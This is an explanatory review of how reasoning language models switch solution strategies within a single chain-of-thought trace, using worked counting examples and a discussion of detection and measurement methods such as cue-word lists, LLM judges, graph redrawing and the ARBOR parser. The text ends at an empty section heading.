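# Strategy switching within a single reasoning trace: how language models abandon one solution method for another, and what the abandoned attempt leaves behind

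## What does it mean for a model to switch strategy inside one reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long working text before it answers. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on a hard problem it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). A model switches strategy when it stops using one solution method partway through the trace and starts using another, such as going from algebra to a geometric picture or from listing cases to a formula. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a response in which the open model QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 separate lines of reasoning about a single problem, moving between algebra, geometry and optimization.

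Switching is useful because the first idea is often a bad one. But unlike a person who starts over on a fresh sheet of paper, the model begins the second method with its work from the first still in the text.

### How the trace gets written

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it takes in the question plus everything it has written so far, and computes a score $z$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

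$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v}/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{t,v'}/T)}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the earlier tokens, and $T$ is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The program then samples one token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A low temperature favors the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one makes the others more likely. Suppose (with invented numbers) that only two tokens are possible: "So", which would continue the current calculation and has a score of 2, and "Alternatively", which has a score of 0. The program picks "Alternatively" about 12% of the time at temperature 1, under 2% at 0.5, and 27% at 2. At temperature 0, by convention, it always picks the top-scoring token. At higher temperatures, two runs on the same question can diverge at a single word,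 so one trace may contain a switch where the other has none.

In practice developers use a fairly narrow range of temperatures. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open model DeepSeek-R1 partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a temperature of 1 for the first stage of this training and 0.7 for the second, where higher values made the text incoherent.

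The model cannot revise a token once the program has drawn it, as *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) points out. Even if the model writes "that was wrong", the wrong lines stay in the trace and are part of the input for every later token. This is why an abandoned attempt can affect later steps, which can draw on its correct results and also on its mistakes. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the inability to revise as the main structural weakness of such models, since an early error can spread through the rest of the trace, and proposes letting the model erase and resample unstable segments. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* proposes a more limited remedy, which redraws tokens within a small window. Diffusion language models fill in a masked text over several passes and can change an early token in a later pass, as *Can You Detect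 the Difference?* (2025) explains. The models in the studies of strategy switching, however, only append tokens.

### Strategy, branch, switch and leftover

The following example is made up, not taken from a model's output. How many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 15?

One strategy is to count in blocks of 15, because the pattern of divisibility repeats every 15 numbers. There are 66 full blocks, with 10 numbers left over. Each block has 6 numbers divisible by 3 or 5 but not both (in the first block they are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12), and the last ten numbers have 5 more, so the total is 66 × 6 + 5 = 401. Another strategy is to add the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5, then subtract the 66 multiples of 15 twice, because they were counted in both groups and should not be counted at all. This gives 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401.

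A *strategy* is the main idea behind an attempted solution, and here there are two, counting in blocks and counting multiples. A *branch* is the steps that follow from one strategy, assumption or case. A *strategy switch* is a point in a trace where the model stops pursuing one strategy and begins a different one for the same goal. A *leftover* is anything from the abandoned branch that stays in the trace, such as a value, equation, candidate answer or assumption.

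Now a constructed trace with a switch in it:

> The pattern repeats every 15 numbers, so count in blocks of 15. 1000 = 66 × 15 + 10, so there are 66 full blocks and 10 numbers left over. Each block has 6 hits: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12. Then the last ten numbers, 991 to 1000... this is getting fiddly. Alternatively, just count multiples. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. The multiples of 15 are the 66 from before. They're in both lists and I want them in neither, so subtract 2 × 66. 333 + 200 − 132 = 401.

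The model switches strategy at "Alternatively". The abandoned attempt produced a 66 and a 6, and the model reuses only the 66 in its second strategy. The 66 was first the number of blocks, but the model now uses it as the number of multiples of 15. Reusing an earlier result saves work, but here the model doesn't check that the two counts are equal. They are, because each full block ends in exactly one multiple of 15 and the ten numbers at the end contain none.

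In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a branch *viable* if a correct complete solution is still reachable from it. Switching away from a viable branch is *premature*; otherwise, the switch is *justified*. The block count was viable and only a few numbers from completion, so this switch is premature. The trace still ends with the right answer, but the label depends only on the branch the model left.

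Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, mark parts of a trace as "failed" attempts, but stress that this means only that the model abandoned them within the trace, whether or not the steps were correct. Every step of the abandoned block count above is correct. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, define an "aha moment" as a point where the model abandons its initial strategy for a qualitatively different one that improves performance. The definition of a switch used here matches this except for the improvement in performance, which is better left out because otherwise switches would help by definition.

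A leftover can also do damage. In this second constructed trace the condition "not by 15" gets lost at the start:

> I need to count the numbers divisible by 3 or 5. There are 66 full blocks of 15, with 10 numbers left over. Each block has 7 hits (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15), so that's 66 × 7 = 462 so far. Alternatively, inclusion-exclusion gives 333 + 200 − 66 = 467, subtracting the 66 multiples of 15 that are in both lists. Going back to the blocks, the last ten numbers add 5, so 462 + 5 = 467. Both methods agree, so the answer is 467.

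Here the model switches, finishes with the second strategy, and then goes back to complete the first as a check. The totals agree, but both are too high by exactly 66, the number of multiples of 15, because both strategies rest on the same misreading of the question. Agreement between two methods is good evidence against an arithmetic slip, since two unrelated slips would rarely produce the same number, but it is no evidence against a misreading that both methods share. This leftover assumption is also much harder to spot than the 66 in the first trace, because every calculation here is correct.

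### Four things that look like a switch

Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark a switch, but they also mark other things, including four that are easy to mistake for a switch.

Correcting a slip is probably the most common change in a trace that isn't a strategy switch. If the model lists five hits in a block and then writes "Wait, I missed 12, so it's 6", it has changed a number but is still counting in blocks. Some studies deliberately group corrections with strategy switches. The annotation rubric in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), for example, uses one category, "backtracking", for both admitted errors and changes of strategy mid-reasoning. This is reasonable for studying self-correction in general, but counts made with that rubric don't measure how often the model changed its method.

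A model that moves from one case to the next in a case split is still carrying out the same strategy. It could solve the example by first counting the multiples of 3 that are not multiples of 5 (267) and then the multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 3 (134), which again makes 401. Real traces can be less orderly. Li and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The model split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it left Case 2, which was still viable, to work on Case 1. It ruled out Case 1 at step 112 and moved on at step 113. Li and colleagues count switches between branches, so they classify step 86 as a premature switch and step 113 as a justified one. Under the narrower definition used here, neither is a strategy switch, because the model was eliminating cases throughout. Their figures therefore include more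 than changes of method, which matters when comparing them with figures from other studies.

A model may also check a finished answer by a second method. If the first trace had reached 401 by blocks and then counted multiples to check, it would not have abandoned anything. But a check can become a rival strategy if it gives a different answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) shows DeepSeek-R1 working out how many ways 8 people can sit around a table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. The model treats the three as one block and gets 120 × 6 = 720, which is correct. Then it tries "another way to think about it", fixes Pierre's seat, and gets 240. That counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. Any of the three can be in the middle, so the total is 3 × 240 = 720. The model misses this factor of 3 and goes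 back and forth, and by its twentieth cycle of reasoning it has a third answer, 480.

Marjanović and colleagues name the kinds of cycle in such a trace. A "re-bloom" is a new way of breaking down the problem that the model follows through, "rumination" is going over an old breakdown again, and an "abandonment" is a new idea dropped almost at once. The re-bloom is the closest to the start of a new strategy. Abandonments are harder to classify. One in the seating trace consists of half a formula and the words "Wait, perhaps not." Two careful annotators could well disagree about whether the model began a strategy there, because the answer depends on how much work counts as beginning one.

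Finally, a model can change its answer without changing its method, or the reverse. If it counts in blocks, gives 396, and then corrects this to 401 after including the last ten numbers it had missed, it has changed its answer within one strategy. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counts "answer switches" by forcing the model to commit to an answer after each step of its reasoning. On a multiple-choice dataset, the forced answer never changed in about half of the examples. But a trace could use several methods and still have no answer switches.

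### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Much of the interest in these events goes back to one passage that DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. It used reinforcement learning that rewarded the correctness and format of responses, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces became much longer.

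*DeepSeek-R1* includes a reasoning trace from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, where $a > 1$. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again, and gets the quartic $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and reevaluates it step by step. The paper presents this as an example of a distinct change in the model's reasoning during training, marked by a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait".

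The printed passage is a strange founding example for research on strategy switching because it shows no new strategy. After the "aha", the model repeats its earlier steps. It squares both sides, isolates the inner root, and is about to square again when the excerpt ends. This is a restart, and at most the beginning of a correction. A switch would have been something like setting $y = \sqrt{a + x}$, so that $y^2 = a + x$ and $x^2 = a - y$. Subtracting these gives $(y + x)(y - x) = x + y$, hence $y = x + 1$, without producing a quartic.

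Later work also questioned how new the behavior was. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions and found "Aha" and "wait" in its responses before any reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites several more studies that find reflection or error correction in base models. It also cites reports to the contrary, including one of self-verification emerging through reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale, but notes that these did not measure how often the base model already used such words. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that such moments seldom make the answer more likely to be right.

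### Why most of the evidence comes from open-weight models

Finding a switch requires reading the trace, which nobody outside the company can do for many commercial models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude models try approaches and abandon those that do not hold up. But users see at most a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, and Google also offers summaries of its models' raw thoughts. A summary that keeps the key ideas may well omit a failed attempt or merge three attempts into one, so it is a poor basis for counting switches.

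Researchers have therefore turned to open-weight models, which anyone can run and whose full output can be recorded. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of frontier models on mostly unsolved mathematics problems, but for this reason analyzed switching only in the open-weight ones. An exception is Feng and colleagues' study, whose ten models included two proprietary ones with accessible traces at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking and Grok 3 mini. Open weights also let researchers edit a trace, make the model continue from the edited version, and examine the model's internal activations, which helps them investigate whether the text reflects the computation behind it.

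The best-studied models are not the most capable, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to more capable models. They may not even apply from one open model to another. When Marjanović and colleagues extended their analysis to two later open-weight models, Qwen3 reasoned much as DeepSeek-R1 does, while OpenAI's gpt-oss showed a very different pattern.

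## How can a switch be detected in a single trace?

Researchers have looked for switches in four ways. They have searched for words that often signal a change of direction, asked a language model whether the change is real, had a language model convert the trace into a graph, and written a program that tracks what has been established at each step.

The two constructed traces from the divisibility problem make good test cases because they clearly show where the model switches from counting in blocks to counting multiples.

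### Lists of switch words

The simplest detector is a program that searches the trace for a fixed list of words and phrases. In both constructed traces, it finds "Alternatively" and correctly detects a switch. The search takes almost no compute, and anyone can reproduce the count exactly.

The lists vary a lot. Feng and colleagues use more than fifty entries, among them "Wait", "Alternatively" and "another approach", but also "Similarly" and "First,". They use the list only to cut a trace into chunks that a model then labels, so a false match does little harm, but the list wouldn't work for counting switches. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro sort their cues into 13 families. Their cues include "scratch that", "dead end", "off-by-one" and "cannot be", which also appears in plenty of ordinary deductions.

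Either list would also match a mere correction, such as "Wait, I missed 12, so it's 6". Without the words "this is getting fiddly. Alternatively, just count multiples.", the first trace would go straight from the last ten numbers to "There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5." A careful reader would still see the switch, but the program would have nothing to match.

How well a word list detects switches also depends on where the traces come from. In their crossword experiments, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the model to begin any reconsideration with "Wait, we need to reconsider." A word search should work better on those traces than on ones where the model chooses its own phrasing.

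### Asking another model to judge

A language model can filter out expressions that only look like a switch. Wang and colleagues read responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and collected expressions that signaled a change of thought. They then used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to find every such expression in a response and classify it as a real change or just a stylistic habit. They treated the real changes as boundaries between "thoughts". This procedure produced the count of 25 lines of reasoning in a single response.

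Llama would presumably split the first constructed trace at "Alternatively" but not at "Wait, I missed 12". Its reliability at this is unknown, because Wang and colleagues report no comparison of its boundaries with human judgments. They do report accuracy for a later stage, in which two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs judge whether a thought could lead to the right answer. Each model is given the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and a thought passes if at least one model gives it the top confidence score. On the final thoughts of 90 responses to AIME problems, this method was right about 29 of the 35 correct thoughts (82.9%) and 45 of the 55 incorrect ones (81.8%). An abandoned thought may be harder to judge than a final one, since it can break off well before any answer.

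d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro built a more cautious detector, which works as follows:

1. A program extracts the reasoning trace and cuts it to 4,096 characters.
2. It searches for any phrase on the cue list. If there is none, the label is "no shift".
3. Otherwise GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, reads the trace with a rubric. The rubric requires an explicit cue and also a "material revision": rejecting a hypothesis, choosing a new candidate answer, changing the method or resolving a contradiction.
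4. GPT-4o returns a verdict with short excerpts from before and after the cue. If it is unsure, or if its output is not in the required format, the label is again "no shift".

The counts are probably too low because every doubtful case is labeled "no shift". Each trace also gets only one yes-or-no label, so the second constructed trace, where the model switches and later goes back, gets the same label as the first. The rubric is broader than this report's definition of a strategy switch, since a new candidate answer reached by the same method can count as a shift.

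To check the labels, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each labeled items "yes" or "no" at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

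Correcting for chance matters a great deal when switches are rare. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had GPT-4o label 500 traces under five differently worded prompts. On traces from before the studied model's training, pairs of prompts agreed 98.3% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement was on "no shift", and chance alone would have produced about 95%. Kappa was 0.66 on these traces and between 0.72 and 0.77 at three later points in training.

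Six volunteers read traces, and GPT-4o matched their majority vote on 18 out of 20. The reported kappa of 0.79 implies a chance agreement of about 51.5%, since (0.90 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.79. The score is good, but the sample is so small that one more disagreement would have lowered it to roughly 0.69. The average kappa was only 0.42 between pairs of volunteers and 0.51 between GPT-4o and individual volunteers. A majority vote is usually steadier than any one voter, so the 0.79 is still meaningful, but it doesn't reflect how much the volunteers disagreed with each other.

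Part of the trouble may be that the volunteers and GPT-4o had different instructions. The volunteers were to say yes only to a clear change of strategy, while GPT-4o's rubric also counted new candidates and resolved contradictions. One of the 20 items shows where this could matter. The problem asks how many values $a$ can take if $a < b$, the greatest common divisor of $a$ and $b$ is 210, and their least common multiple is $210^3$. The model compares prime exponents, gets $a = b = 210$, notices that this conflicts with $a < b$, and starts comparing exponents again in a different way. GPT-4o labeled this a shift. The model at least tries to resolve a contradiction, but one could just as well say that it compares prime exponents throughout.

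The search for cue words needs its own check because GPT-4o cannot change a "no shift" result from that stage. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had people read 100 responses without cue words, and they found no qualifying shift. If "qualifying" included the rubric's requirement of an explicit cue, this result was close to guaranteed. Otherwise, it is informative, but mainly about the small model that wrote the responses, which had 1.5 billion parameters and a prompt that capped its output at 750 tokens. The cut at 4,096 characters also hardly affects outputs of that length, but it would remove about nine-tenths of a 10,000-token trace.

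### Redrawing the trace as a graph

A judge that reads the whole trace needs no cue word to start from. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own extended reasoning switched off, rewrite each trace in Graphviz, a plain-text language for describing diagrams. Each distinct reasoning step becomes a node. Claude draws an arrow from step A to step B if B uses information from A, and it attaches each new attempt to the earlier step from which it started, not to the dead end just before it. It colors successful steps light blue and failed attempts light pink. A count of the colors gives the Failed-Step Fraction:

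$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

Here "failed" means only abandoned, so a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still have a failed-step fraction of zero. Feng and colleagues note that this happens even when Claude can identify the final answer as wrong.

One possible graph of the first constructed trace has eight nodes:

1. The problem statement.
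2. There are 66 full blocks, with 10 numbers left over.
3. Each block has 6 hits.
4. Start on the last ten numbers.
5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5.
6. There are 66 multiples of 15.
7. 333 + 200 − 132 = 401.
8. The final answer.

Nodes 3 and 4 are clearly pink. Node 2 could be pink or blue, because it belongs to the abandoned count but the model takes its 66 from there. The fraction is 3/8 if node 2 is pink and 2/8 if it is blue. Splitting the steps more finely would also change the fraction. The second constructed trace contains a switch and a wrong answer, but it would probably score zero because the model returns to the block count and completes it, so neither method ends up abandoned.

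The Failed-Step Fraction measures how much of the work the model abandoned, not how many times it switched strategies. One long dead end can give the same value as five short ones. A failed calculation or an abandoned case within a single strategy also adds failed (pink) nodes. Every node counts equally, so a step of 2,000 tokens has the same weight as a step of 20.

The graph can still help locate a switch. For their experiments on deleting failed branches, Feng and colleagues also asked Claude to quote the first 20 words of every step and to name the last successful step before each failed branch. A program then matched the quotations to the original text, allowing for small misquotations. The matches show where each abandoned attempt starts and ends, whether or not any phrase in the trace marks the change.

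The weakness is that Feng and colleagues report no comparison of the pink nodes with human labels. All of Claude's graphs compiled without error, but this shows only that the code was valid. They did find 90% agreement with human labels on 30 traces, but that was for a different task, in which another model, Llama 4 Maverick, sorted chunks of text into new progress and review of earlier work.

### Tracking the state of the solution

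Unlike these methods, ARBOR (Li et al., October 2026) computes whether the branch the model left would have worked, for certain kinds of puzzle. It tracks how a solution's intermediate results, open branches and constraints change from step to step.

The first stage is a parser, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which assigns each step in the trace one of seven operations. *Derive* adds a result, *assume* opens a branch, *verify* records the outcome of a check, *prune* closes a branch, *confirm* commits to an answer, *restate* repeats a result, and *meta* covers remarks with no content, such as "Let me think." The parser also writes each step's content in a fixed vocabulary, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" have the same form. It labels each step five times, and the majority label is kept.

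In the second stage, a program that uses no language model replays these operations and builds a tree. Each node holds an intermediate result and the state of the puzzle at that point, such as which numbers are still unused. To work out which node each new step refers to, the program uses the step's content where it can, but sometimes it also needs the wording. In one trace, the model had been trying to make 44/3 from 4 and 9. It then wrote "Another angle: let's think about fractions" and, a little later, "9*4=36". Because of that announcement, the program treats the multiplication as the start of a new attempt.

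The third stage applies fixed rules, some of which use what Li and colleagues call an oracle, a routine that computes whether a node is viable or dead. The oracle works differently for each of the three kinds of puzzle they used. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house, it compares the state with the unique solution. For the 24 Game, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, it works through the arithmetic on the numbers that remain. For PlanBench, a set of planning problems such as restacking blocks, it runs a planning program from the current state. If the model leaves a hypothesis or subgoal that is still viable, ARBOR records an abandonment.

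For example, in a 24 Game with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model thinks of multiplying 12 by 2 and looks for a way to make 2. It tries 7 − 1, which gives 6, and considers a couple of other ideas with 7. At step 16 it writes "Alternatively, maybe using 8 and 12 together", and at step 17 it computes 12 − 8 = 4. The oracle finds that multiplying 12 by 2 could still have worked, as 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) = 24, so step 17 counts as an abandonment.

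ARBOR has no setup for the divisibility problem, but its operations fit the first constructed trace fairly well:

| Text in the trace | Operation | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| "count in blocks of 15" | assume | opens a branch for the block count |
| "66 full blocks and 10 numbers left over" | derive | adds a result to that branch |
| "Each block has 6 hits" | derive | adds another result |
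| "this is getting fiddly" | meta | none |
| "Alternatively, just count multiples" | assume | opens a second branch |
| "333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5" | derive | adds a result to the second branch |
| "333 + 200 − 132 = 401" | derive | adds the answer |

With an oracle for this problem, ARBOR would label the switch in the first trace premature. In the second trace, the block count already contains a false result, 7 hits per block, so the oracle would classify the branch as dead and the switch as justified, even though the model had not detected the error.

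The sentence about "the 66 from before" is missing from the table because it is hard to label. It looks like a restatement of an earlier result, but the 66 is now the count of something else, so a parser that labeled it *restate* would attach it to the wrong fact.

Such errors matter because each one can alter the tree that later steps build on. Li and colleagues report that the parser's accuracy was at least 0.89 on every task, not counting errors that leave the tree unchanged. Their reference traces average about 390 steps, so at 0.89 accuracy a trace could contain about 40 mislabeled steps. They also developed the parser on the same 120 traces they used to measure its accuracy, and a review on fresh traces was still in progress when they published.

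### How ARBOR compares with switch words

Li and colleagues asked four language-processing researchers to review steps that ARBOR or simpler methods had flagged. The reviewers saw each step in context and judged whether it showed the failure it was flagged for. For abandonment, they had to agree that the model was leaving an attempt that could still have worked. Precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the reviewers confirmed. Recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method flagged.

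For abandonment, ARBOR had a precision of 32% and a recall of 71%, against 27% and 62% for switch words. The reviewers confirmed 14 of 44 steps for ARBOR and 12 of 44 for switch words, and the recall figures correspond to 15 and 13 of the same 21 confirmed steps. A difference of two cases on each measure is too small to establish that ARBOR is better. Only one reviewer read each case, so agreement between reviewers (kappa) could not be measured. The 21 confirmed steps all came from the cases under review, so a premature switch that no method had flagged could not lower any method's recall.

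People find it hard to judge from the text whether an unfinished attempt would have worked, so this does not show that two-thirds of ARBOR's abandonments are mistakes. The reviewers could not decide in 11 of the abandonment cases. After Li and colleagues showed them the oracle's result and the steps leading to the abandoned branch, they settled nine of these and agreed with the oracle in seven. Where the puzzle has a computable answer, the oracle is probably more reliable than the reviewers on whether an attempt would have worked. But the reviewers' doubts should count for more on whether the model had really left the attempt or was still working on it.

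ARBOR did much better on other kinds of failure. The reviewers confirmed 78% of the steps it flagged as unsupported deductions, compared with 9% for a process reward model (a model trained to score individual steps) and 11% for a method based on the model's confidence in its tokens. For cases where the model kept searching after finding a correct solution, the figures were 77% for ARBOR and 11% for a text-based measure of redundancy. For repetition, measuring the similarity of nearby sentences worked about as well as ARBOR (62% against 64%).

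Li and colleagues also tried to tell incorrect traces from correct ones using counts of ARBOR's failure types. They report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random incorrect trace gets a higher score than a random correct one. With trace length factored out, ARBOR reached 0.95 and five simpler signals together reached 0.91, although the simpler signals did better on ZebraLogic. This is weak evidence about switches because one of the failure types is committing to an answer that contradicts the task, which comes close to being wrong by definition.

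According to the oracle, half of the steps with a switch word left a branch that was already dead (58% on ZebraLogic, 47% on the 24 Game and 51% on PlanBench). Counting "alternatively" and similar words therefore mixes justified switches with the rest in roughly equal parts, at least for Qwen3-8B on these puzzles. The rest were not all premature switches, since ARBOR labeled only about 3% of the steps with a switch word as abandonments.

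### Switches that no word announces

Conversely, Li and colleagues found a switch word in only a quarter of the steps that ARBOR labeled as abandonments. Some of the others may have a switch word in a nearby step. In the game with 1, 7, 8 and 12, "Alternatively" appears in step 16 and the abandonment in step 17, so a step-by-step comparison would miss the connection. But many abandonments do seem to have no switch word. In the 24 Game, the model explicitly closed the branch it was leaving in only about 10% of abandonments, and otherwise began something else with the old attempt still open.

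Methods that start from cue words miss silent switches, because the judge only checks passages that contain a cue word. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge this and describe their counts as conservative. Asking a model to redraw the whole trace avoids the problem in principle, but nobody has measured how many silent switches this finds.

ARBOR's count of switches is much higher than a count based on switch words, and perhaps too high for detecting changes of strategy. Steps where its program records any move from one node to another make up 22% of all tokens, while steps with a switch word make up 3.9%. On the 24 Game, a move between nodes occurs about every seven steps, often from one combination of numbers to the next. Trying 7 − 1 and then 12 − 8 is a change of branch, but most people would call both part of the same strategy of trying combinations until one works.

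The method is also hard to extend to ordinary mathematics. The 24 Game has four numbers and four operations, so a program can check every continuation. In an open-ended problem, the next step could be almost anything, including a correction of an earlier mistake, and in that sense a correct solution nearly always remains reachable. Li and colleagues therefore exclude mathematical proof and open-ended reasoning from ARBOR's scope. They also tuned the parser to the style of Qwen3 traces and tested it only on those, so anyone using it on another model family would have to tune and validate it again.

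## How can switches be measured across many sampled solutions?

One trace can show that a model switched strategy but not how often it does, so researchers sample many solutions to each question and count the switches. The result depends a good deal on what they count and which traces they compare.

### Per trace or per token

Researchers measure switching as the share of traces with at least one switch, the average number of switches per trace, or the number of switches per 1,000 tokens. All three measures can be misleading when traces differ in length.

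Suppose a model switches methods at random points, on average once every 2,000 tokens. Its 2,000-token traces will average one switch, and 63% of them will have at least one. Its 10,000-token traces will average five, and 99% will have at least one. By either measure the long traces look more prone to switching, although the model is equally likely to switch at any given point. The share of traces with at least one switch is also near 100% both for a model that averages five switches per trace and for one that averages 25, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

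Counting switches per 1,000 tokens removes this effect but can create the opposite one. If two models each change method once per problem, but one uses 2,000 tokens and the other spells out every step in 10,000, their rates are 0.5 and 0.1. The result also depends on how the researcher combines traces. If one trace has one switch in 1,000 tokens and another has one in 9,000, pooling the tokens gives 0.2 per 1,000, but averaging the two traces' rates gives 0.56. A switch also lengthens the trace, because the second method takes up tokens, so dividing by length cancels part of what the researcher wants to measure.

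Token size varies between models, so Feng and colleagues measured length in characters. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait" per 1,000 tokens, rather than switches. A few traces with many such words could produce a high rate. The share of traces with a switch is probably the easiest single number to interpret, if trace lengths are reported with it.

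### Comparing traces for the same question

Hard questions tend to produce longer traces and more wrong answers. If they also produce more switches, switching will look harmful when solutions to easy and hard questions are pooled, even if it does no harm.

Feng and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each trace only with others for the same question. They sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions. For trace $i$ of question $q$, let $m_{qi}$ be the quantity of interest, and let $y_{qi}$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They subtracted the question's mean from both:

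$$\tilde m_{qi} = m_{qi} - \bar m_q, \qquad \tilde y_{qi} = y_{qi} - \bar y_q$$

They then correlated $\tilde m$ with $\tilde y$ across the questions on which a model's 16 traces included both right and wrong answers. They had dropped the other questions because $\tilde y$ is always zero there, which leaves no way to compare right answers with wrong ones.

Their quantities were length, the share of text spent on review, and the Failed-Step Fraction, but $m$ could just as well be the number of switches. Here is an invented example with two questions:

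| Question | Right, among traces that switched | Right, among traces that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Hard | 4 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| Both together | 8 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

In the pooled sample, traces that switched are right less often than those that didn't (50% against 69%), and the correlation between switching and being right is −0.19. Within each question, though, traces that switched are right more often, and the correlation is +0.13 after subtracting each question's means. A sample of 32 traces is too small to estimate either correlation reliably, but the example shows that pooling questions can reverse the correlation's sign.

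The method keeps only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and these differ from model to model. Feng and colleagues spread their 16 traces over four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0 (except for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allowed only 1.0). If a higher temperature causes both more switches and more errors, the two will be correlated within a question even if neither affects the other. Subtracting a separate mean for each temperature would fix this but leave very few traces in each group. Even with temperature accounted for, a within-question correlation doesn't show that switching caused the failure, because a trace that begins with a bad idea is more likely both to switch and to fail.

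### When do two solutions use the same approach?

To find out which strategies a model moves between, researchers must first decide which solutions share a strategy. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model, which is given all the sampled traces for a problem at once and asked to group them by main idea. In the paper's example, $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, two solutions that use the quadratic formula share a strategy even if one shows more steps, while factoring into $(x-2)(x-3)$ is a different strategy.

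Differences in wording are a poor measure of differences in approach, though they are easier to compute. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, reworded solutions without changing the approach, for instance by writing $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$. They then compared the texts by overlap in word pairs and by distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). On both measures, this light rewording put solutions with the same approach farther apart than solutions with different approaches. When they trained a small model with a reward for varied wording, the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.52.

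Lee and colleagues therefore define the term explicitly. Two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry;
- the structures set up to solve the problem, such as an explicit formula or a recurrence;
- the viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or geometry without coordinates.

Lee and colleagues give their judge, GPT-5.2, even stricter instructions. It should separate two solutions only if the difference is central to the proof, and merge them when in doubt. If a single sentence can explain why both methods work, they usually belong together. Lee and colleagues added these rules because the judge in early trials split solutions over differences in notation and checking steps. Under these rules, the judge would probably still separate the block count from the count of multiples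 in the divisibility problem, because the first uses a repeating pattern and the second corrects for an overlap.

To test the definition, 17 people with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of solutions, with two judges per pair. The two judges agreed on 80% of the pairs. Lee and colleagues had picked the pairs so that about half shared an approach, so chance would give roughly 50% agreement, and 80% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Agreement was 91% on intermediate algebra but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability, a kappa of about a third. The divisibility problem is a counting problem, so people might well disagree about its strategies too.

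Judges like GPT-5.2 are reliable on clear cases but close to guessing on the ones that people dispute. GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It matched the label on 62 of the 64 pairs where the two annotators agreed, but on only 6 of the 16 where they disagreed and Lee and colleagues settled the label themselves.

The choice of questions also matters, because a model can hardly switch methods on a problem that has only one. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. They found that 49% of the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench met this criterion, but only 9 of the 1,319 school word problems in GSM8K did.

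### Counting the strategies in a sample

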